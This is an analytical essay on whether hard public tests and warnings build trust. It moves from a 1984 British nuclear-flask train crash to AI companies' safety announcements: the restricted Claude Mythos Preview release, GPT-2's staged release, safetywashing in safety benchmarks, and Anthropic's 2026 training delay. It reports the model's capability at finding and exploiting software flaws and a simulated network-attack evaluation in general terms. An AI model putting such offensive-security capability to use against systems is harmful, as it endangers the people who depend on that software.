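The crash could also have gone wrong in public, and the engineers had only one attempt. The Board thought failure very unlikely because its contractor had already run quarter-scale crashes. The model flask kept its water in every one, although most of them sheared a fitting off the lid and some took the head off a bolt. The sociologist Harry Collins called this sort of performance a "display of virtuosity", as distinct from an experiment. But a rehearsed public test still signals confidence, because a sensible company would hold one only if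 it expected to pass, and the Board had good grounds for expecting that.

It is less clear that a bad flask would have failed, because the Board's own measurements showed that the crash was a much gentler test than the drop four months earlier.

| | Drop, March 1984 | Train crash, July 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | About 30 mph | 100 mph |
| What the flask hit, or what hit it | A massive anvil that did not give way | A locomotive that crumpled |
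| Peak force on the flask | 75 meganewtons | 29 meganewtons |

A locomotive crumples in a collision and absorbs much of the energy, but the anvil in the drop test doesn't yield, so the flask absorbs nearly all of it. A flask too weak to pass the drop test could therefore still have survived the train crash. The Central Electricity Generating Board had predicted this and said so in a technical pack for the day, but few television viewers can have known that the dramatic train crash was an easier test than the drop.

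Viewers wanted to know whether a flask would survive a train crash. The crash showed them directly, whereas to draw that conclusion from the drop test they had to trust an engineer's account of how the forces compared. Since the flask had passed both tests, people had good reason to think that this design could withstand a severe collision. Tso and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2007, although Tso worked for Arup, which had been the Board's main contractor. They also cited the original project's estimate that an accident as severe as the staged one would happen about once in 75,000 years.

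The Board tested a new flask because the workshops that prepared the test had no license to handle radioactive material. The flask was of a design the Board was introducing to replace its original ones, so the crash was weaker evidence about any older flasks still in use. It was even weaker evidence about the flasks for the Board's more modern reactors, which have much thinner steel walls.

On the fourth condition, people certainly feared a high-speed crash, but some critics thought a fire would be worse. In Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006), the consultant John Large argued that the standard tests did not represent the most severe accidents, especially a long tunnel fire like the one in the Summit Tunnel in 1984. The fuel in this type of flask can itself burn, which would spread radioactive material over a long distance. Large also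 objected that some railway viaducts are far higher than nine meters, but the Board's engineers had estimated that a flask would hit rock from a height of more than 20 meters only about once in 100 million years. The crash produced only a brief flash of fire, however, so it could not reassure anyone about a long one.

Other objections had nothing to do with the flask, so no train crash could have answered them. One protester asked what use it was to get the fuel safely to Sellafield if the plant then leaked radioactive material into the sea. The Railway Magazine conceded that he had a point.

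### Whether it changed anyone's mind

Baker thought the crash was about the best money he ever authorized, and said the Board never again heard of any problems with transporting the fuel. Garside, writing for the National Railway Museum in *Operation Smash Hit!*, says more cautiously that the critics mostly fell silent. But there seems to be no poll of public opinion on the flasks from before and after the crash, so these claims of success are unsupported.

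Baker's claim is also too strong. The Anti-Nuclear Network's *Break the Nuclear Chain* (1990) reports that a Birmingham group had been campaigning against the nuclear trains since October 1987. The group had collected 9,200 signatures on a petition to the city council and had recently begun holding a monthly torchlight vigil as the train went through at midnight. The campaigners cited a report by Large's firm that flasks could fail in realistic accidents. The crash may still have persuaded the wider public, because a few thousand people can sign a petition while many more have stopped worrying. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had also given people a new reason to be afraid.

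The public still widely distrusted the nuclear industry after the crash, whatever its effect on confidence in the flasks. In a poll of March 1986, a few weeks before Chernobyl, 70% of respondents thought Sellafield was unsafe and only 17% believed the Energy Secretary's assurances (Hansard, 1986). Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can say whether the crash had reduced that distrust a little.

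### Letting people look around

Long before the crash, the Board was inviting people into its power stations. Trawsfynydd, a nuclear plant in Snowdonia, was receiving 8,000 to 10,000 visitors a year by 1967. In 1977 about 240 players gathered for the finals of the British Monopoly championships on top of a working reactor at Oldbury, near Bristol. An open day at Hinkley Point in the mid-1970s drew a huge crowd, and visitors could stand on a running reactor. Peter Webster, who managed Oldbury, remembered that most visitors seemed more comfortable after their visit.

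Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and people who choose to spend a day at a nuclear plant may already be less frightened of it. A visit is also a poor test of safety, because a badly run reactor would look much like a well-run one on almost any open day. A reassured visitor has learned that the place is clean and the staff are friendly, but little about the chance of an accident.

The Board's everyday relations with its neighbors may have been better evidence. Many of the staff lived near the plants, often with their families, and would have shared the consequences of an accident. This made them vulnerable in roughly the way O'Neill looks for, unlike an advertising agency in London. Local councils, residents and the emergency services also sat on a liaison committee at each plant. These committees carried information between the plant and the community, but had far less power than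 the citizens' board in Slovic's study.

This effort had not won over the wider public by the early 1980s. In 1981, more than 200 speakers gave 1,300 talks for the Board to over 50,000 people. The next year Baker studied surveys of opinion around Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, where the Board wanted to build a new reactor. He wrote to his colleagues that too many people thought the Board was secretive or untruthful, and that few understood or believed what it told them. He asked for more effort, money and imagination. The train crash was partly a result of that request.

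### Why a similar crash failed in Nevada

The Nevada Initiative's advertisement of a train ramming a waste cask looks like the same idea, but almost half the people who had seen the campaign said they did not believe it. Distrust alone does not explain the difference well, since the British Board was hardly trusted either.

Nevadans saw an edited film of a past crash. The industry would never have paid to broadcast a cask splitting open. Even if nine out of ten casks had failed, a company could have shown the same few seconds of the one that survived. The film therefore gave viewers little reason to trust the casks more, whereas the British audience watched a test before anyone knew the result for certain.

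The two audiences also had different worries. In Britain the fuel trains were already running, and people along the line could learn much of what they needed to know from a test of whether a flask would survive a crash. Nevadans were mainly being asked to accept a permanent waste site, and they could learn little about the site from the strength of a cask.

People who believe in hard public tests can therefore explain why the British crash might have worked when the other did not, but nobody knows whether it did. If pollsters had asked the British public in August 1984 whether the crash had made them more favorable to nuclear power, the answers might have been as discouraging as those in Nevada.

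## The view that AI companies' safety announcements are advertising

AI companies often announce that their own product is dangerous and that they are handling it carefully, and many critics regard these announcements as advertising. A company that calls a new model too dangerous to release is telling investors and customers that the model is extremely powerful, and it also looks responsible. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because they can't use the model, and journalists repeat it because it is alarming. If no disaster follows, the company can credit its own caution.

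In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies hoping to become some of the most valuable in history need to be selling extraordinary technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilization. He thinks the risks may be real and accuses no one of lying, but he says a warning can still work as a sales pitch, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

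### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

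An attacker who finds a software flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to crash or take over a machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, compares the new model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and woke up to a complete exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, names the model's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

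Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models, and that the people who maintain important software needed a head start. It also said it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

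The public got much less evidence. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents they kept secret. Anyone who later sees one of these documents can recompute its code and confirm that Anthropic had not changed the text. A hash can show that Anthropic already had a particular exploit in April, but not how many of the model's other findings were mistakes.

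### The objections

In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with existing automated security tools. She also noted that the company had not published a false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. A tool that reports 10,000 flaws is far less useful if 9,000 of them are not real, and much less alarming if an ordinary scanner would have found the other 1,000. Khlaaf also objected that the restricted release let Anthropic present a lack of independent checking as a public service.

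*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, made a similar complaint. The launch posts gave the large figure for previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's system card, the 244-page technical report on the model, contained no count of them and used the word "thousands" only once, in a passage about something else.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say about themselves. He thought some early independent tests made Mythos look more like a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a handful of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

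The philosopher Shannon Vallor objected that talk of this kind makes the public feel powerless. Her objection would stand even if every claim about Mythos were true. People who think a technology is too powerful for them to influence may leave decisions about it to the companies that make it.

Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted alongside Khlaaf, was less skeptical. He thought the claims looked substantial and did not see the affair as security theater. The programmer Simon Willison titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

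### GPT-2 in 2019

The skeptics had in mind the precedent of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release it because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and released a much smaller version instead. Three of the seven people credited with the original post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

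Many researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld the large version of GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a common view among academics that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it back only to generate media hype. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo. The researcher Matt Gardner complained, in a post quoted by The Next Web, that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive, according to VentureBeat.

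Jeremy Howard was undecided. He estimated that another organization could reproduce GPT-2 for about $100,000, probably after a couple of months. The delay would give people some time to prepare, but $100,000 would not deter a government running a disinformation campaign. The cost would mostly keep the model away from small groups that might use it to study defenses.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions with pauses in between to look for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) describes this as a way to allow time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. The first version was 8% of the full size, the May version about a quarter, and the August version about half. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and some researchers told MIT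 Technology Review that the replications had made withholding the model pointless (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after announcing it, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". To critics, this looked like proof that the original warning had been hype.

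OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2 is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Its representatives later explained that they had not been sure the model was dangerous, but could not be confident it was safe. The headlines about an AI too dangerous to release were much more definite. The worry also had some basis. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI could also easily have missed some misuse, as it acknowledged.

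The episode shows that a company can get enormous publicity from a danger it only suspects, and that the publicity won't shrink if the danger never appears. But GPT-2 is an imperfect guide to Mythos. Anthropic was mostly describing what its model could already do in 2026, which outsiders with access can test, whereas OpenAI was predicting in 2019 what other people might do with its model.

### The alleged motives

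Critics who call a warning "marketing" can mean quite different things by it, and each accusation needs its own evidence.

The most common accusation is that when a company calls its model dangerous, it is advertising how powerful the model is. Internal messages planning an announcement as publicity would support this, as would proof that a company had knowingly exaggerated. Higher sales would not be enough, because a truly powerful model would also sell well. Critics mostly argue from companies' incentives, although Anthropic's own posts lend them some support. In the announcement that called Mythos Preview too risky for general release, Anthropic also reported that it had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests, and listed the price partners would pay once their credits ran out. In May the company promoted Claude Security, which uses its publicly available models to scan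 business customers' code for flaws. Anthropic was therefore warning about a problem while selling part of the solution, as makers of locks and smoke alarms also do.

One of Serazio's own findings counts somewhat against this accusation. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. If fear sold AI to ordinary consumers, companies would probably use more of it in their advertisements. The warnings may still impress investors and corporate buyers.

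A second accusation is that warnings about future catastrophe distract from harms that AI is already causing. To support this, critics would need to show that newspapers or lawmakers paid less attention to present harms after a prominent warning than they otherwise would have. The two subjects compete for space, but a frightening announcement could also make people more interested in AI's problems generally. The accusation applies more naturally to warnings about human extinction. It fits the Mythos case poorly because criminals were already attacking faulty software, and Anthropic put the current cost of cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year.

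Others suspect that companies want rules that would favor incumbents. Expensive safety requirements, for example, are easier for a large developer to meet than for a start-up, and a ban on releasing powerful models openly would remove competition from free models. The best evidence would be lobbying records showing that a company supported rules that burdened its rivals and opposed rules that burdened itself. The Mythos announcement contains only hints. Anthropic said it was in discussions with American officials and invited other developers to join it in setting industry standards, but it also suggested that an independent body might be the best home for the work. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was hardly a convenient result for the company but is weak evidence of what it wanted in April.

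The limited release did favor incumbents more directly, because some of the world's largest technology companies could use Mythos Preview on their own code before smaller competitors could. Anthropic explained that so many people depend on these companies' software, which is true, but early access still gave the companies an advantage.

The most mundane suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and presented a shortage as a precaution. Outsiders don't have the data on its available chips that would largely settle the matter. The price of $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) is some evidence of a shortage. At that rate, $100 million in credits would buy at most 800 billion tokens of output, a large but limited amount for a company to supply. But a shortage and a security worry would both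 lead a company to limit access to a small group of users. The difference should show later, because a company short of capacity should widen access when new data centers open, while one worried about danger should wait for better safeguards even if it has computers to spare. Both explanations could also be true.

### Self-serving claims and false claims

None of these motives would make Anthropic's claims about Mythos false. But a company that gains from calling its model powerful will be tempted to do so whether or not it is, so its claim is weak evidence. The arithmetic is the same as for a reassurance campaign. In a hypothetical case, a company would announce a dangerous capability 90% of the time when its model had one and 60% of the time when it did not. A listener who thought the capability 50% likely before the announcement should then raise her estimate to 60%. If the company were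 equally likely to make the announcement in both cases, her estimate should stay at 50%.

Newport's advice to discount the companies' claims amounts to staying at 50%, which is defensible. But the available tests mostly contradict his suggestion that Mythos was little more than a tuned version of Opus 4.6.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests that April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. No one was defending the simulated network,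 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

On May 22, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the error rates that Khlaaf had asked for. By its own estimate, the model had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these.

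| Reviewers' verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and as serious as the model had estimated (high or critical) | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

A false-positive rate of 9.4% is low enough to make the tool very useful. The severity figures are worse than those Anthropic published at launch, when its contractors checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. The two samples are not directly comparable, since the later one covers only flaws that the model rated as serious. The claim of "thousands" in April was extrapolated from a small number of checked reports, but it now looks about right, because 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900, not counting what the partners found in their own software.

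Khlaaf's other complaint, about the missing comparison with existing tools, has held up better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. The research group combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 major organizations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but they were also spending far more to look for them, partly with Anthropic's credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

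The best comparison came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Curl is unusually well checked, so this result would not apply to most software, but it supports the view that Anthropic had exaggerated the novelty of one of the two skills it was advertising.

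### Safetywashing

Companies can also advertise safety by presenting ordinary product progress as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how benchmarks meant to measure safety make this possible. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. A developer could then train a bigger model, watch its safety scores rise, and announce that it had made AI safer.

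To check, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They arranged the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and adjusted every column to the same scale. They then used a standard statistical method to find the weighting of the tests, called PC₁, that best captured the differences among the models. Each model *i* gets a single score:

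capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by it and by each safety benchmark, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

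| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
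| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. By this measure, TruthfulQA is at least as similar to general knowledge tests as those tests are to each other.

The choice of formula can produce the same problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a model's calibration error to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. A developer could therefore report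 better calibration when the second model is only more accurate. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

A safety property that correlates highly with a model's general capabilities can still be valuable. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, even if it improved only because it was bigger. But the developer would have built the bigger model anyway, so it can't credit the improvement to special care. The bigger model may also be more dangerous in other ways. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but might be judged less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

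Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, along with the habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research and the wish to please grant-makers. Their correlations show that companies could mislead the public, but cannot show that any company meant to. As an example of a misleading practice, they cite Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a test of social bias. The company reported, as a safety measure, results on a set of BBQ questions whose answers are in the accompanying text. BBQ's creators had included these questions only as a point of comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

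The practice seems to have continued. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. They also found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models quite differently, a problem the earlier study had not looked for. Either some of these benchmarks are poor tests, or their designers mean different things by words such as "bias".

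*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, and because of how the test is scored, a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 out of 1. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones at least some of the time.

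They also compared 18 models on three of these benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, getting only 4% right. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so Llama may have done well partly because it was too weak to do much harm. Meta could still have truthfully advertised that Llama had the best AgentHarm score of the 18.

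## The view that the companies' warnings are sincere and worth the suspicion

People who defend the AI companies' warnings think some developers sincerely believe their products are dangerous. They accept that the warnings attract suspicion from skeptics, who might take them for advertising, but think these companies have to give them anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always informed the public about the risks of AI, "even when this gets us accused of hype".

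### Scott Alexander's three arguments

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied directly to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He went through the motives they allege (hype, distraction and rules that favor incumbents) and called all of these stories "clearly false".

He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, now campaign about the danger. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Others gave up jobs at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not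 to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry, since Hinton, Bengio and the survey support it independently of anything Anthropic and OpenAI say. But Alexander gives no matching survey of company employees, so "just as concerned" goes beyond his figures. The researchers were also estimating the long-term risk from AI in general, whereas a launch announcement is about one model. Coxon's resignation supports the warning but also counts against Anthropic, because he agrees with Amodei that AI is dangerous and thinks the company is adding to the danger.

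Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he discussed the risk at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition to prevent such a race.

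Amodei had no AI product to sell in 2013, so he can't have adopted the belief to sell one. Hedley's presentation is especially useful evidence because its audience was inside the company and it therefore can't have been publicity.

But a company can make commercial use of a sincere belief. Amodei's early worries do not explain why the Mythos announcement included benchmark scores and prices. Money may also influence what a worried person decides to do. The people who feared AI in 2013 and now run AI companies are the ones who decided that the best response was to build it, and that decision has paid them very well. We also can't infer much about other executives from Amodei's sincerity. Hedley remembers that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept answering the proposal by asking how the company would raise more money and win.

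Alexander's last argument is that if the companies were plotting in this way, the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Later events give him some support, because a company that cared only about sales could surely find a less troublesome way to advertise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

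Still, companies do sometimes try bad plans, as the nuclear industry did in Nevada. Sincere warnings may also help large companies without anyone planning it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. If that is right, the biggest developers benefit. Alexander's case is strong against the claim that the fear is fake, but much weaker against Serazio's milder claim that a warning can work as a sales pitch whatever the speaker intends.

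### Amodei's explanation for the distrust

Amodei thinks the public would distrust AI companies even if they stopped warning people. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem but denied that warnings were the main cause. He wrote that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry and always suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He traced the causes back decades and saw AI as only the latest example. He saw no use in a "glitzy marketing campaign", because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He said that actually curing cancer would work. In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered such benefits.

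The experience in Nevada supports his view of the marketing campaign. His account of the cause is harder to check. It is convenient for him because it places little of the blame on his own warnings, and he offers no evidence that separates the old distrust from any that the warnings have added. The old distrust may also feed suspicion of the warnings, since someone who already thinks that companies always have hidden motives has more reason than most to wonder why one of them is calling its own product dangerous.

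A cure for cancer developed by AI would be very hard to fake, and people would be right to conclude from it that AI is useful. They would learn much less about whether AI is safe, because a model could be brilliant at medicine and still be difficult to control. Trusting its safety because of the cure alone would be unwarranted.

### Whether Anthropic could have announced Mythos differently

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, people who took the danger seriously argued online about whether the company had brought the suspicion on itself. Some thought the doubters were reasoning sensibly, because companies rarely turn down revenue. Someone who knows nothing about Anthropic should therefore find an ordinary company with a commercial motive more likely than an unusually ethical one making a sacrifice. The polished website for Project Glasswing, which looked like a product launch,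 could only strengthen that impression.

On this view, Anthropic should have arranged access for its partners quietly and let the AI Security Institute announce what the model could do. It could also have tested other developers' models on the same tasks and been more open about its own financial interest. The critics worried that each warning that looks self-serving or poorly supported reduces the public's limited patience for warnings, and that people may then ignore a later one that matters more.

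Others doubted that a quieter approach would have helped. They feared that news of the model might have leaked and that people would then have accused Anthropic of leaking it on purpose, which seems reasonable given that more than 50 organizations were involved. They also pointed out that the announcement was mainly for security specialists and governments, who needed to act whatever the public thought. And if companies needed overwhelming proof before disclosing a danger, they would disclose fewer dangers.

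The critics have the stronger argument about the order of events. The institute published its results that same month, so Anthropic could probably have waited for them without losing much, and the first public claim about the model's hacking ability would then have come from an organization with nothing to sell. But whatever Anthropic announced, people would still have had one reason for suspicion, because if the partners fix the flaws in time, no disaster happens and the warning looks like hype in hindsight. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2.

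### The training delay of November 2026

For most of 2026, skeptics could say that Anthropic had given up little to back its calls for caution. In June, the company raised the idea of a coordinated global slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that the company was holding back.

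In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a set of voluntary limits as "a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants lawmakers to pass. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and to guard its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

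Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had restricted its staff's use of one model, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

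*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time these measures would gain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep observing them as AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
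| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and all such forecasts are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. During a wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

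An act can be sincere and still achieve very little. Someone who gives a month's wages to a hopeless cause has shown that she believes in it. A company's act is stronger evidence of sincerity if it costs more than a company that only wanted to look careful would be likely to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of sincerely worried companies would announce a particular delay, and so would 40% of companies that only wanted the credit. An observer who was 50% confident that a company was sincere should become 67% confident after it announces the delay. If the delay were so expensive that only 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the others would accept it, she should become 86% confident.

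Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecast casts doubt on this as well as on the benefit. If Anthropic's research continued almost as before, the company may have given up only a few days of its lead. Its shares also rose by 7% or 8% that morning, which would be surprising if investors thought the company had made a large sacrifice. Weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have caused the rise, but investors clearly did not regard the delay as a disaster.

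The delay may also have required no sacrifice from Anthropic. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is a fair point, although it depends on employees being willing to speak.

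The staff transfers, paused releases and security fixes are better evidence of sincerity than the six-week delay, which got the headlines. More than 100 people would stop building models to do other work, and a model that is not on sale earns nothing from customers. Anthropic also says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

However, all of them are reversible, and Anthropic has changed its mind before. The Tech Trenches post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that in February 2026 the company removed from its safety policy a commitment that could have blocked a release. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when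 doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. After an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

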